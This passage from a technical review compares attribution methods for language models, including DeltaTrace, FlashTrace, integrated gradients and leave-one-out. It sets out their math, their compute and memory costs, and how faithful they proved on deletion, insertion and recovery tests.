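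3. Replace all the chosen prompt tokens with the end-of-sequence token, which normally marks the end of a text. Run the model again with the same response.
4. Go back through the network once. At each operation, use the values from both runs to compute a slope, and multiply by this slope instead of the derivative.
5. For each masked token, multiply the slopes that arrive at its embedding by the change in the embedding between the two runs, and add up the products.

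For an operation with one input and one output, the slope is the change in the output divided by the change in the input. This is a secant slope, the slope of a straight line through two points on a curve, while a derivative is the slope at a single point. For $\min(x, 1)$ with $x = 0$ in the masked run and $x = 2$ in the real one, it is

$$\frac{1 - 0}{2 - 0} = 0.5$$

The input changed by 2, so $x$ gets 0.5 × 2 = 1, which equals the change in the output. Integrated gradients with five right endpoints gave 0.8 for the same function. If an input has the same value in both runs, DeltaTrace uses the ordinary derivative.

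The secant slope is closely related to LRP's identity rule, which divides the output by the input and so gives the slope of a line from zero. DeltaTrace instead draws the line from the value in the masked run. It also handles the rewritten function, $1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$, correctly. The constant is the same in both runs, so it gets none of the change, and $x$ again gets 1.

Products need another rule, because both factors can change. If $a$ and $b$ change by $\Delta a$ and $\Delta b$ from masked values of $a_0$ and $b_0$, their product changes by

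$$\Delta(ab) = b_0\, \Delta a + a_0\, \Delta b + \Delta a\, \Delta b = \bar{b}\, \Delta a + \bar{a}\, \Delta b$$

where $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{b}$ are the averages over the two runs. The term $\Delta a\, \Delta b$ exists only because both factors changed, and DeltaTrace splits it equally between them. Suppose an attention weight rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and the value it multiplies rises from 1 to 5. The product rises from 0.2 to 4.0, a change of 3.8. The weight gets 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 and the value gets 0.5 × 4 = 2.0, which add up to 3.8. Derivatives at the real input would give 3.0 and 3.2, for a total of 6.2.

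The final step of a language model turns logits into log-probabilities, and the derivatives of this step shrink when the model is confident. Suppose the vocabulary contains only "noir" and "blanc", and the probability of "noir" is 0.5 in the masked run and 0.99 in the real one. Its log-probability rises by 0.68, while the gap between the two logits grows from 0 to 4.60. At the real prompt, the derivative with respect to the gap is only 0.01, so multiplying it by the change in the gap would account for only 0.05 of the rise. The secant slope is 0.68 / 4.60, or about 0.15, and multiplying it by the same change accounts for the full rise.

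For a full vocabulary, DeltaTrace uses

$$\Delta \log p_y = \Delta z_y - \sum_v w_v\, \Delta z_v$$

where $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$. The ordinary gradient has the same form, with each token's probability as its weight. DeltaTrace instead computes $w_v$ from the token's probabilities in both runs. It divides the change in the probability by the change in its logarithm, which gives a number between the two probabilities, and rescales these numbers to sum to one. Attention's softmax gets a similar rule.

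### Why the contributions add up

At every operation, DeltaTrace chooses slopes $d_j$ that reproduce the change in the output from the changes in the inputs:

$$\Delta h = \sum_j d_j\, \Delta a_j$$

Let $m_h$ be the slope that arrives at $h$ from the operations after it, so that $h$'s contribution to the score change is $m_h\, \Delta h$. Multiplying both sides by $m_h$ gives

$$m_h\, \Delta h = \sum_j (m_h d_j)\, \Delta a_j$$

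The backward pass sends the slope $m_h d_j$ to input $j$, so the inputs' contributions add up to exactly what $h$ contributed. The pass begins at the span score, with a slope of 1 and a contribution of $\Delta F$. Each step replaces an output's contribution with those of its inputs, keeping the total the same, until only the embeddings are left. Tokens that are the same in both runs have zero change, so their scores are zero. The scores of the masked tokens therefore add up to the measured difference, apart from rounding.

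The sentiment classifier $f = x_2 + x_1 x_2$ shows what happens when an input feeds several operations. Let "very" go from 0 to 1 and "good" from 0 to 3. The output rises by 6, half from the addition and half from the product. "Very" gets the average of "good", which is 1.5, times its own change of 1. "Good" gets a slope of 1 from the addition and 0.5 from the product, and their sum times its change of 3 is 4.5. Integrated gradients gave the same scores.

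The slopes inside the network depend on the two runs but not on the target. DeltaTrace is therefore linear in the score, and one backward pass from the span score gives the column totals of the attribution table. Computing the rows separately would still take one backward pass per response token, although all of these passes could use the same two forward runs.

Secant slopes could also help with jumps. Suppose a function is 0 below $x = 1$ and 1 from there on. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, integrated gradients assigns it an attribution of 0, while the secant assigns it the full change of 1. This suggests a way to handle models that switch between experts, but Liang and colleagues don't give a rule for expert routing.

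### Putting the reasoning in the target

Hops are a response to a particular choice of target. When Pan and colleagues attribute only the answer, most of the weight goes to the reasoning, so FlashTrace needs further steps to get from the reasoning to the prompt. DeltaTrace can include the reasoning in the target instead. If $x$ is the prompt, $r$ the reasoning and $a$ the answer, the span score of the whole response is

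$$\log p(r, a \mid x) = \log p(r \mid x) + \log p(a \mid x, r)$$

The first term captures the prompt's effect on the reasoning, and the second captures its remaining effect on the answer. One backward pass covers both, without multiplying shares along a route.

But this explains why the model wrote the whole response, which can have other causes than the answer. Take the earlier prompt in which Tom has 7 apples and buys 5 more, and the model has to say whether he has more than ten and write numbers as digits. It reasons that there are "12" apples and answers "yes". The prompt tokens that matter depend on the question:

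| Question | The 7 and the 5 | The instruction to use digits |
|---|---|---|
| Why "yes", given that the reasoning says "12"? | matter little | doesn't matter |
| Why this reasoning and this answer? | matter | matters |
| Why "yes", whatever reasoning the model might write? | matter | doesn't matter |

Users who ask about an answer often have the last question in mind. Its target is the probability of the answer over all possible reasoning:

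$$\log p(a \mid x) = \log \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, r)$$

The sum has far too many terms to compute, so one would have to estimate it by sampling the model's reasoning many times under each version of the prompt. Neither hops nor a longer target gives this quantity. Hops are at least meant to give more weight to the reasoning that the answer depended on, though in this example they also passed weight to the instruction.

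The difference grows with the length of the response. Suppose an instruction about tone adds 0.01 to the log-probability of each of 1,000 reasoning tokens, and a fact in the prompt raises the probability of the answer from 0.1 to 0.9. The instruction contributes 10 to the span score and the fact only 2.2. This ranking is right for someone who wants to know why the response reads as it does, but misleading for someone checking the answer.

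Liang and colleagues use both kinds of target. To find relevant evidence, they attribute the full response in tasks that involve retrieving facts from a long text or combining several facts. They attribute only the answer in tasks that involve following a chain of variable assignments.

### What an exact total leaves open

DeltaTrace's total is exact only for the comparison the user chooses. A prompt full of end-of-sequence tokens is unlike normal text, and a different masking token would change the score difference that DeltaTrace divides. The result also depends on which tokens are masked.

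DeltaTrace never masks the response, so "chien" stays in place in both runs. In the made-up score for "noir", "dog" therefore gets 0, as in the earlier table with the prefix held fixed. The total is still exact. Adding "chien" to the target would capture any influence "dog" had on the choice of "chien", but it would also include everything else that made "chien" likely.

Even for a single fixed comparison, many divisions have the right total. You and colleagues illustrate this for LRP with the product $x_1 x_2 x_3$, where the inputs are 2, 3 and 4 and the output is 24. A computer can multiply the first two numbers first or the last two first. Splitting each product equally then gives different scores for the same function. With a baseline of zero, DeltaTrace's rule for products gives the same scores as LRP's:

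| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, computing $(x_1 x_2)\, x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Equal split, computing $x_1 (x_2 x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Average of two orders of change, computing $(x_1 x_2)\, x_3$ | 12 | 0 | 12 | 24 |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley values | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |

The third row follows a rule that DeltaTrace uses in some layers. Models such as Qwen3.5-9B replace part of their attention with a memory that they update after each token. For these layers, Liang and colleagues apply one order of change to the whole sequence of updates, then the opposite order, and average the results, instead of splitting each product equally. In the small example, one order gives all 24 points to $x_1$ and the other gives them all to $x_3$, so $x_2$ gets nothing, although the output would be 0 without it.

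You et al. also tested the effect of grouping matrix multiplications differently in small attention networks without softmax, trained to recognise handwritten digits. Two networks had the same weights and computed the same function, but multiplied their matrices in a different order. AttnLRP's scores for the two had a correlation of 0.79, while those from integrated gradients were identical. In a standard transformer, softmax comes between the two multiplications, so nobody can regroup them this way. AttnLRP's division of the total among the inputs still depends on the order in which the architecture combines them, and checking the total can't show whether a different division would describe the model better.

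## Passes, time and memory

We compare the methods' compute in forward passes over the whole prompt and response, counting a backward pass as two forward passes. Our example uses a prompt of 1,000 tokens, a response of 200 tokens and 50 integration steps.

In the formulas below, $n$ is the number of prompt tokens, $m$ the number of response tokens and $s$ the number of integration steps. The last column converts the units into time for a model with 8 billion parameters. *AttriBoT* uses the standard estimate of two operations per parameter per token, which gives about $1.9 \times 10^{13}$ operations for one pass over 1,200 tokens. An A100, a common data-centre GPU, takes 0.06 seconds at its peak speed. Real software runs well below the peak, so the times are lower limits.

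| Calculation | Formula | Forward-pass units | Time at peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency, span score | $1 + 2$ | 3 | 0.2 s |
| DeltaTrace, span score | $2 + 2$ | 4 | 0.2 s |
| Integrated gradients, span score | $3s$ | 150 | 9 s |
| Saliency, each response token, forward pass kept | $1 + 2m$ | 401 | 25 s |
| Saliency, each response token, forward pass repeated | $3m$ | 600 | 37 s |
| Leave-one-out, each prompt token | $n + 1$ | 1,001 | 1 min |
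| Shapley values, 20 sampled orders | $20n + 1$ | 20,001 | 21 min |
| Integrated gradients, each response token, forward passes kept | $s(1 + 2m)$ | 20,050 | 21 min |
| Integrated gradients, each response token, forward passes repeated | $3sm$ | 30,000 | 31 min |
| SIG, span score | $3sn$ | 150,000 | 2.6 h |

To explain each of 200 response tokens separately, software can run one forward pass, keep its results and run a backward pass from them for each token. This takes 1 + 200 × 2 = 401 units. A simpler loop repeats the forward pass for every token and takes 200 × 3 = 600 units. The actual total for the loop is about 8% lower, because early response tokens have a shorter prefix and the average input is therefore 1,100 tokens long instead of 1,200.

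Integrated gradients multiplies either figure by 50. All the response tokens can also share a forward pass at each integration step, because the look-ahead mask keeps later tokens out of earlier predictions. Attributing the span score instead of each token separately saves more. Integrated gradients on the span score takes 150 units, less than half of what plain saliency takes when it runs once per response token.

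The figure for Shapley values assumes the sampling method that Miglani and colleagues describe, with tokens as features, so every order takes 1,000 passes.

SIG comes last because it runs a separate 50-step path for each prompt token. Masking each token in turn gives the same scores before rescaling and takes 1/150 of the computation.

The figures for the gradient methods fall if the software skips the weight gradients. A backward pass then takes about one unit instead of two, so saliency on the span score takes 2 units, saliency per token takes 201, and integrated gradients on the span score takes 100. Leave-one-out stays at 1,001.

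Almost all of CAGE's computation goes into filling the attribution table. Tracing influence through the finished table takes under a quarter of a million multiplications for each token explained, because CAGE redistributes the weight of at most 200 response tokens over fewer than 1,200 columns.

### What batching changes

A batch is a set of inputs that a GPU processes together. Software can put all 50 integration steps in one batch, or all 1,000 altered prompts for leave-one-out, because none of them depends on another.

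Fifty integration steps take 150 units of arithmetic whether they run together or in turn. Batching them shortens the wait only while the GPU has spare capacity. Generating text leaves much of a GPU idle because the model handles one new token at a time, but a pass over 1,200 known tokens leaves far less idle. Batching therefore helps most with short texts. Spreading the work over several GPUs shortens the wait further.

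The steps of some loops have to run in order. Greedy search can't test a second token before it has chosen the first, TracLLM has to discard groups of passages before it splits the rest, and FlashTrace uses the scores from one hop as the weights for the next.

### Where the memory goes

Batching also takes memory, because a backward pass reuses every layer's results. For example, a model with 32 layers that stores 20 vectors per token in each layer needs about 5 MB per token if each vector has 4,096 two-byte numbers.

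Attention adds a second item. Each attention head computes a weight for every pair of tokens, and some software stores these weights as a full map. With 32 heads in each of the 32 layers, the maps quickly become the larger item:

| Tokens in prompt and response | Stored vectors | Attention maps |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 6 GB | 3 GB |
| 5,100 | 27 GB | 53 GB |
| 10,000 | 52 GB | 205 GB |

The weights of a model with 8 billion parameters take another 16 GB. An 80 GB GPU could therefore hold about six integration steps at a time for the 1,200-token example. A batch of all 50 steps would need about 460 GB.

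Running many backward passes from one forward pass doesn't multiply the stored results in this way, but the results have to stay in memory until the last backward pass is done. Removal methods don't need to keep these results because they use no backward pass.

Recomputation saves memory but takes more time. The software stores only a little from each layer and recomputes the rest when the backward pass reaches that layer. This adds about one forward pass, so saliency on the span score goes from 3 units to 4. DeltaTrace uses recomputation and needs the values from two runs, so it goes from 4 units to about 6.

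Software can also avoid storing attention maps by computing them in small blocks and discarding each block after use. Liang and colleagues do this in DeltaTrace, so its extra storage grows linearly with text length. Attention computation still grows with the square of the length, because every pair of tokens needs a weight.

Pan and colleagues measured the trade for FlashTrace on a model with 4 billion parameters and a context of 2,048 tokens:

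| Attention maps | Time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| Stored for all layers | 1.98 s | 35.4 GiB |
| Recomputed one layer at a time | 2.81 s | 13.4 GiB |

Recomputing reduced memory use by 62% but took 42% longer. This is a good trade-off for most users, since fitting the run on the GPU matters more than saving a second.

### Making leave-one-out cheaper

Leave-one-out takes a lot of compute because it runs many forward passes, each over nearly the whole text. For long prompts, Pan and colleagues removed sentences instead of tokens, which they say typically cuts the run time by a factor of 20 to 50. In the example with 1,000 prompt tokens, sentences of 25 tokens would reduce the number of passes from 1,001 to 41, but all the tokens in a sentence would get the same score.

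*AttriBoT* combines several other ways to reduce computation. The first is to cache the keys and values that attention computes for each token. In a decoder-only model, these depend only on that token and the ones before it, so when the 600th token is removed, the keys and values of the first 599 stay the same and can be reused.

Caching saves about half of the prompt computation on average. It saves nothing on the response, which comes after the prompt and must be recomputed every time. For 1,000 prompt tokens and 200 response tokens, caching reduces the total from 1,001 units to about 584, a factor of 1.7. *AttriBoT* calculates a factor of 2 because it doesn't count the question and response, and it measured a factor of 1.6 in practice.

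Caching changes the scores only by rounding errors. But it relies on the look-ahead mask, so it works much less well in an encoder-decoder model, where removing one source word can change what the encoder computes for every other word. Integrated gradients can't use caching, because each integration step changes the prompt from the first token on.

The second way to save computation is to search from coarse to fine. The search first removes whole paragraphs and keeps the few with the highest scores, then removes single sentences from a shortened prompt containing only those paragraphs. MExGen's search is similar, but here the shortened prompt also reduces the computation in each later pass.

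The third is to use a proxy, a smaller model from the same family. The large model writes the response, and the small one measures how much less likely that response becomes when a sentence is removed from the input. A variant uses the small model only to pick the most promising sentences, then scores those with the large one.

Take a prompt of 100 equally long sentences in ten paragraphs, and let the unit be one sentence processed by a 70-billion-parameter model. Exact leave-one-out makes 100 passes over 99 sentences each. *AttriBoT*'s formulas, which ignore the question and the response, then give:

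| Procedure | Cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Exact leave-one-out | 9,900 | |
| With cached keys and values | 4,950 | 2 times |
| Paragraphs first, then the 20 sentences of the best two | 1,280 | 7.7 times |
| 8-billion-parameter proxy | 1,131 | 8.8 times |
| The proxy, then the large model on the best ten sentences | 1,221 | 8.1 times |
| Cache, paragraphs first and proxy together | about 73 | about 135 times |

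Rescoring the best ten sentences with the large model provides a check on the proxy. It adds only 90 units, because each pass covers nine sentences instead of 99.

*AttriBoT* tested these savings with Llama 3.1 70B on questions about supplied texts, which averaged around 40 to 50 sentences or paragraphs per example. In the fastest settings, the combined procedure was over 300 times faster than exact leave-one-out and 30 times faster than generating the response. These figures imply that exact leave-one-out takes about ten times as long as generation.

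The paper measures efficiency in GPU-seconds, the running time multiplied by the number of GPUs. The 70-billion-parameter model ran on several GPUs, while the small proxies ran on one. If the large model used four, a 300-fold saving in GPU-seconds would cut the running time only 75-fold.

The approximations were fairly accurate. On one dataset, scores from an 8-billion-parameter proxy had a correlation of 0.94 with the large model's scores, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter proxy had a correlation of 0.88. A paragraph's score nearly equalled the sum of its sentences' scores, with a correlation of 0.97. At a 300-fold saving, agreement with people's choice of important sentences was only 10% lower than for exact leave-one-out. A proxy from a different model family did somewhat worse.

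These results measure how closely the approximate scores match exact leave-one-out scores. They don't improve how leave-one-out handles redundancy, and the paper advises users to remove duplicate passages from the prompt first.

### What FlashTrace saves

FlashTrace attacks the loop over response tokens instead. Let $M$ be the number of target tokens, $N$ the number of tokens in the prompt and response together, and $D$ the length of the model's vectors. Tracing token by token measures how much each of the $N$ tokens contributed to each of the $M$ targets, and every measurement involves $D$ numbers. In each layer, the work is therefore proportional to

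$$M \cdot N \cdot D$$

FlashTrace adds up the attention weights first, which takes about $M \cdot N$ additions of single numbers. Its vector calculations, one per source token, then take about $N \cdot D$ operations. For $K$ hops, including the first one from the answer, the total is

$$K \cdot N \cdot (M + D)$$

Suppose the prompt has 100 tokens, the response has 5,000, and each vector has 4,096 numbers. With one recursive hop, $K$ is 2, and the formulas give a more than 1,100-fold saving.

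Pan and colleagues describe the result as linear in the length of the context and call the remaining $M \cdot N$ term negligible because adding single numbers takes little compute. But in this example, $M \cdot N$ is already larger than $N \cdot D$. $N$ includes the response, so the term also grows with the square of the response's length. The additions may well be quick in practice, but the method isn't linear for very long reasoning, and neither is the forward pass before it.

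The measured saving is large but smaller than the formulas suggest. The formulas leave out the forward pass and other work that both methods do. For a 5,000-token target and a 100-token prompt, FlashTrace took under 20 seconds, while Information Flow Routes, run token by token, took over 38 minutes. The paper reports a speedup of more than 130 times. The test machine had five GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, so the result doesn't show what would fit on an ordinary computer.

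The paper also reports that integrated gradients can take more than 10 hours for a response of this length. The 10-hour figure may be an estimate, because the paper's timing chart shows the method running out of memory on longer texts. It is plausible for a token-by-token run, since a model with 8 billion parameters would need about 11 hours on one A100 at peak speed with 20 integration steps per token.

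However, 20 steps on the span score take only 60 units, or about 16 seconds at the same speed. Real software would be slower, and it would probably have to recompute some results instead of storing them to fit into memory. Even so, nearly all of the 10 hours comes from repeating the method for each response token, which a linear method doesn't need to do to produce one set of scores. Information Flow Routes isn't linear, so it can't skip the repetition, and comparing it with FlashTrace is fairer.

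With a long prompt and a short answer, there is much less for FlashTrace to save. Pan and colleagues also timed three methods on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that usually have brief answers:

| Context | AttnLRP | Information Flow Routes | FlashTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | 1.19 s | 5.10 s | 3.58 s |
| 4,096 tokens | 2.63 s | 12.71 s | 9.12 s |

FlashTrace's speed advantage over Information Flow Routes shrinks from 130 times to 1.4 times, and AttnLRP is about three times as fast as FlashTrace. Doubling the context made FlashTrace take 2.5 times as long, so its running time grew faster than linearly.

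The paper reports that exhaustive tracing takes 11.2 seconds per question and FlashTrace takes 0.72 seconds. Both methods finish in seconds, although the caption describes a reduction "from hours to seconds". Exhaustive tracing is practical for reasoning of this length.

### Other measured times

Liang and colleagues compared DeltaTrace with FlashTrace on 16 examples, using Qwen3-8B as the model and one recursive hop for FlashTrace. They ran each method three times per example and added up the median times.

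| | DeltaTrace | FlashTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Total for 16 examples | 11.40 s | 12.16 s |
| Average per example | 0.71 s | 0.76 s |
| Peak memory, including the model | 18.76 GB | 21.49 GB |

A 6% difference in time on 16 examples is too small to matter. The difference in memory is larger than it looks, because the model's weights alone take about 16 GB if stored in a 16-bit format. That would leave roughly 3 GB for DeltaTrace itself and 5 to 6 GB for FlashTrace.

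VTRACE, the method for images in *Tracing the Evidence*, calculates its table of token-to-token scores once and reuses it for any target. The table comes from the model's attention layers, without separate backward passes, so extra rows add almost no time. Explaining one stretch of the response typically took 0.24 seconds, and explaining every generated token took 0.26 seconds.

At around 3,000 tokens, VTRACE used 31 GB of memory and AttnLRP used 87 GB. AttnLRP was the fastest method in Pan and colleagues' HotpotQA test, but a user with a single 80 GB GPU couldn't have run this version on a text that long.

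These times come from different models, GPUs and text lengths, so only comparisons within one paper are meaningful. In each paper, the developers timed their own method and set up the competing methods themselves.

### Which loop dominates

The number of repetitions depends on the shapes of the prompt and the response. Here are the forward-pass units for three cases, again with 50 integration steps and with forward passes kept where possible:

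| Calculation | Short answer: prompt 1,000, response 5 | Long prompt: prompt 30,000, response 200 | Long reasoning: prompt 1,000, response 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency, span score | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Saliency, each response token | 11 | 401 | 10,001 |
| Integrated gradients, span score | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Integrated gradients, each response token | 550 | 20,050 | 500,050 |
| Leave-one-out, each prompt token | 1,001 | 30,001 | 1,001 |

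The units differ between columns because one pass covers about 1,000 tokens in the first, 30,000 in the second and 6,000 in the third.

For a short answer, most of the computation comes from altered inputs, either integration steps or removals, and the loop over response tokens adds little. Explaining each of the five tokens separately takes little extra computation with saliency, and less than four times the computation with integrated gradients.

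When the prompt is long, leave-one-out, which removes tokens one at a time, takes more compute than any other method in the table. Both the number of passes and the length of each pass grow with the prompt, so once the prompt is much longer than the response, doubling it at least quadruples the compute. Larger units, coarse-to-fine search and caching save the most compute on long prompts. Gradient methods take the same number of passes for any prompt, but they may run out of memory on long ones.

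For long reasoning, the loop over response tokens accounts for most of the computation. A full table takes 10,001 units with saliency and half a million with integrated gradients. Removing the prompt tokens one at a time fills the table's prompt columns in 1,001 passes. Tracing influence through the reasoning also requires scores for the earlier response tokens, and removing those too brings the total to about 6,000 passes.

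Working with sentences makes such tracing practical. With 200 reasoning sentences and 40 prompt sentences, saliency needs one backward pass per reasoning sentence, or 401 units in all. Leave-one-out needs 240 passes: one for the original text, 40 for the prompt sentences and 199 for the reasoning sentences, excluding the last.

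## Whether the extra computation buys faithfulness

More computation doesn't reliably make attribution scores more faithful. In tests on open-ended generation, integrated gradients did about as well as a single gradient, which takes about a tenth of the time. Newer methods for long reasoning beat the alternatives in most published comparisons, but those comparisons leave out plain gradients. Part of the lead also probably comes from the choice of target.

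### What the tests measure

The deletion test behind RISE and MAS masks the highest-scoring prompt tokens first and rescores the response after each step. Take "The dog is black" and its translation again, and rescale the span score so that it is 1 with the full prompt and 0 with every prompt token masked. With made-up values, two rankings might give these curves:

| Tokens masked | Order: black, dog, is, The | Order: The, is, dog, black |
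|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Area under the curve | 0.29 | 0.69 |

The ranking that starts with "black" has the lower RISE because the score falls sooner.

An insertion test starts with every token masked and restores the highest-scoring ones first, so a larger area is better. With the same values, restoring "black", "dog", "is" and "The" in that order gives scores of 0.40, 0.90, 0.95 and 1, for an area of 0.69. The opposite order has an area of 0.29.

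The two tests can disagree when the prompt contains redundant evidence. In the museum example, passages A and B both gave the opening time and passage C listed ticket prices. Suppose a method ranks them A, C, B. This ranking does well in an insertion test, because A alone should restore most of the score. It does poorly in a deletion test, because the score stays high until B is removed last. To do well on deletion, a method has to rank all the evidence for the answer near the top, whereas insertion only requires enough evidence there to restore the score.

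MAS also checks the sizes of the scores. If $f_k$ is the rescaled score after $k$ steps and $r_k$ is the share of the attribution on the tokens that are still unmasked, MAS is the area under

$$f_k + \lvert f_k - r_k \rvert$$

Suppose a method gives 50% of its attribution to "black", 40% to "dog" and 5% each to "is" and "The". The remaining share matches the first curve exactly, and MAS and RISE are both 0.29. If the method gives 90% to "black", 5% to "dog", 3% to "is" and 2% to "The", the ranking and RISE stay the same, but MAS increases to 0.41.

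Pan and colleagues print this formula with the share already masked in place of the remaining share. That must be a misprint, because they report MAS values as low as 0.106. The printed formula could not give a value below 0.5, because the masked share averages more than 0.5 when a method masks its highest-scoring tokens first. Liang and colleagues, who used the same released test, describe it with the remaining share.

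Some details of the released test make it less sensitive. It masks 5% of the prompt tokens at each of 20 steps, so with a 1,024-token prompt the first step masks about 51 tokens, and the order among them makes no difference. It also replaces each point on the curve with the lowest value so far, so the curve doesn't show any rebound in the score after further masking.

Recovery is the share of the known evidence that a method ranks near the top, and measuring it requires no masking. If a 1,000-token prompt contains 40 evidence tokens and 24 of them are among the top 100, recovery is 60%. With 200 evidence tokens, it couldn't exceed 50%. Recovery measures how well a method finds the evidence the model should have used, which is a good but imperfect guide to the evidence it did use, so Pan and colleagues kept only examples that the model answered correctly.

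### Plain gradients against many gradients

In 2021, Ding and Koehn compared plain gradients with SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, which both require more computation. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over copies of the input with random noise added, and they used 30 copies. They ran integrated gradients with 100 steps.

One of Ding and Koehn's tests used grammatical agreement. After "the consultant that loves the parents", the next verb should be singular to agree with "consultant", so an attribution method passed if it scored "consultant" above "parents". If the model wrongly predicted a plural verb, "parents" had to score higher. The choice of verb can also depend on meaning, so they replaced the model's last layer with one that predicted only singular or plural. They ran a similar test for gendered pronouns.

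They tested faithfulness through stability. Replacing "nun" and "son" with "woman" and "boy" shouldn't change which positions matter for the pronoun "she", so the scores before and after should correlate. The scores should also correlate with those from a smaller model trained to imitate the original. These are the results for a 16-layer transformer, where the stability figures come from cases with the expected prediction:

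| Test | One gradient | SmoothGrad, 30 gradients | Integrated gradients, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right noun scores higher, verbs in news text | 55% | 84% | 73% |
| Right noun scores higher, pronouns in documents | 67% | 96% | 83% |
| Correlation after swapping nouns, verb sentences | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Correlation after swapping nouns, pronoun sentences | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Correlation with smaller model, verbs in news text | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
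| Correlation with smaller model, pronouns in documents | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.22 |

SmoothGrad and integrated gradients both did better than the plain gradient on agreement. SmoothGrad beat integrated gradients in every row with less than a third of the gradients, so where a method took its gradients mattered more than how many it took. SmoothGrad's advantage didn't carry over to every architecture. On a QRNN, a type of recurrent network, swapping nouns in the pronoun sentences left a correlation of 0.57 for the plain gradient and only 0.18 for SmoothGrad.

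The agreement test measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, because a model can choose the right verb for a strange reason. Stability is also weak evidence of faithfulness. A method that always gave the first word the top score would be perfectly stable, but the user would learn nothing about the model from it.

In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) tested plain gradients, 16-step integrated gradients and other methods on open-ended generation with two current models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models answered "why" questions about short stories and continued Wikipedia biographies.

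Their test zeroes token embeddings at random, with probabilities that depend on the attribution scores. Let $\Delta$ be the distance between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the change, and let $\Delta_0$ be that distance when every embedding is zero. The two measures are

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{\max(0,\; \Delta_0 - \Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0} \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{drop}}}{\Delta_0}$$

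For sufficiency, a token's score is its chance of staying. For comprehensiveness, it is the chance of being zeroed. Higher is better for both.

An earlier version of this test, from the *ReAGent* paper, has a serious flaw because methods with larger average scores keep more words. When Huang and Chan ran it on film reviews, random scores got a sufficiency of 0.132, well ahead of 0.089 for integrated gradients and 0.087 for gradient size. The random scores kept 80 words on average, while the two gradient methods kept 18 and 21.

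To correct for this, they raise all the scores to a common power, chosen so that the average hits a fixed target. For instance, scores of 0.81 and 0.09 average 0.45, while their square roots, 0.9 and 0.3, average 0.6. They repeat the test for targets from 5% to 95% and take the area under the resulting curve. Averaging their generation results over both models and both datasets gives:

| Method | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
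|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| Gradient size | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Gradient × input | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Integrated gradients, 16 steps | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Attention in the last layer | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Value zeroing | 0.47 | 0.74 |

The three gradient methods are practically tied. All three clearly beat random scores on sufficiency, so the test can detect differences, but the 16 steps of integrated gradients brought no improvement over a single gradient. On the larger Llama-3.1-70B, integrated gradients did worse than both plain-gradient methods in all four generation comparisons, and its comprehensiveness was lower than that of random scores on both datasets.

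Huang and Chan also ran a version that reuses the attention weights from the original text, so that masking changes only the information each token carries. On the two smaller models, integrated gradients scored below gradient × input in seven of eight generation comparisons. It also did slightly worse on conventional deletion and insertion tests for classification.

Sixteen steps may be too few, since Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300 to reach a small completeness error. But in Enguehard's tests on classifiers, going from 50 to 250 steps barely changed comprehensiveness, so more steps would probably not make a large difference here.

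Value zeroing, which blocks the information from one token at a time, provides the best evidence in this table that extra computation helps. It took about 70 times as long as a gradient and had the highest comprehensiveness, but also the lowest sufficiency apart from random scores. However, last-layer attention, which needs almost no extra computation, achieved about two-thirds of the same gain in comprehensiveness over random scores. The comprehensiveness results are also noisy. For Mistral's biographies, random scores got 0.62 and gradient × input got only 0.48.

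### FlashTrace's results

Pan and colleagues compared FlashTrace with five other methods on MoreHopQA and on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. They used Qwen-3 8B and 100 correctly answered examples from each. Lower is better throughout:

| Method | MoreHopQA RISE | MoreHopQA MAS | MATH RISE | MATH MAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashTrace | 0.128 | 0.205 | 0.348 | 0.446 |
| Information Flow Routes | 0.146 | 0.228 | 0.354 | 0.490 |
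| Context length probing | 0.249 | 0.348 | 0.362 | 0.491 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.249 | 0.347 | 0.380 | 0.520 |
| ReAGent | 0.265 | 0.368 | 0.388 | 0.536 |
| AttnLRP | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.368 | 0.524 |

Context length probing measures how a prediction changes as the available context grows. On MoreHopQA, FlashTrace's RISE is 12% lower than that of its closest competitor, Information Flow Routes, but on MATH the difference is under 2%.

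The evaluation also included eleven retrieval and reasoning tasks with prompts of 1,024 tokens. FlashTrace had the lowest RISE on ten of them, counting one tie. The exception was a task that requires following a chain of variable assignments over four hops, where Information Flow Routes scored 0.102 and FlashTrace 0.110. Information Flow Routes had a better MAS than FlashTrace on six of the eleven tasks. FlashTrace seems to rank tokens slightly better overall, but the sizes of its scores are often less accurate.

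FlashTrace also beat Information Flow Routes and AttnLRP on Llama-3.1-8B. It stayed ahead of both on HotpotQA when the test included wrong answers and used prompts of 2,048 and 4,096 tokens.

Its largest reported advantage was in recovering the planted variable assignments. However, Liang and colleagues reran the recovery test on the same model and got very different results for the competing methods. Both papers selected the top 10% of tokens for these two tasks:

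| Method | Two hops, Pan and colleagues | Two hops, Liang and colleagues | Four hops, Pan and colleagues | Four hops, Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information Flow Routes | 14% | 81% | 25% | 70% |
| AttnLRP | 21% | 83% | 23% | 71% |
| FlashTrace | 70% | 72% | 76% | 68% |
| DeltaTrace | | 94% | | 71% |

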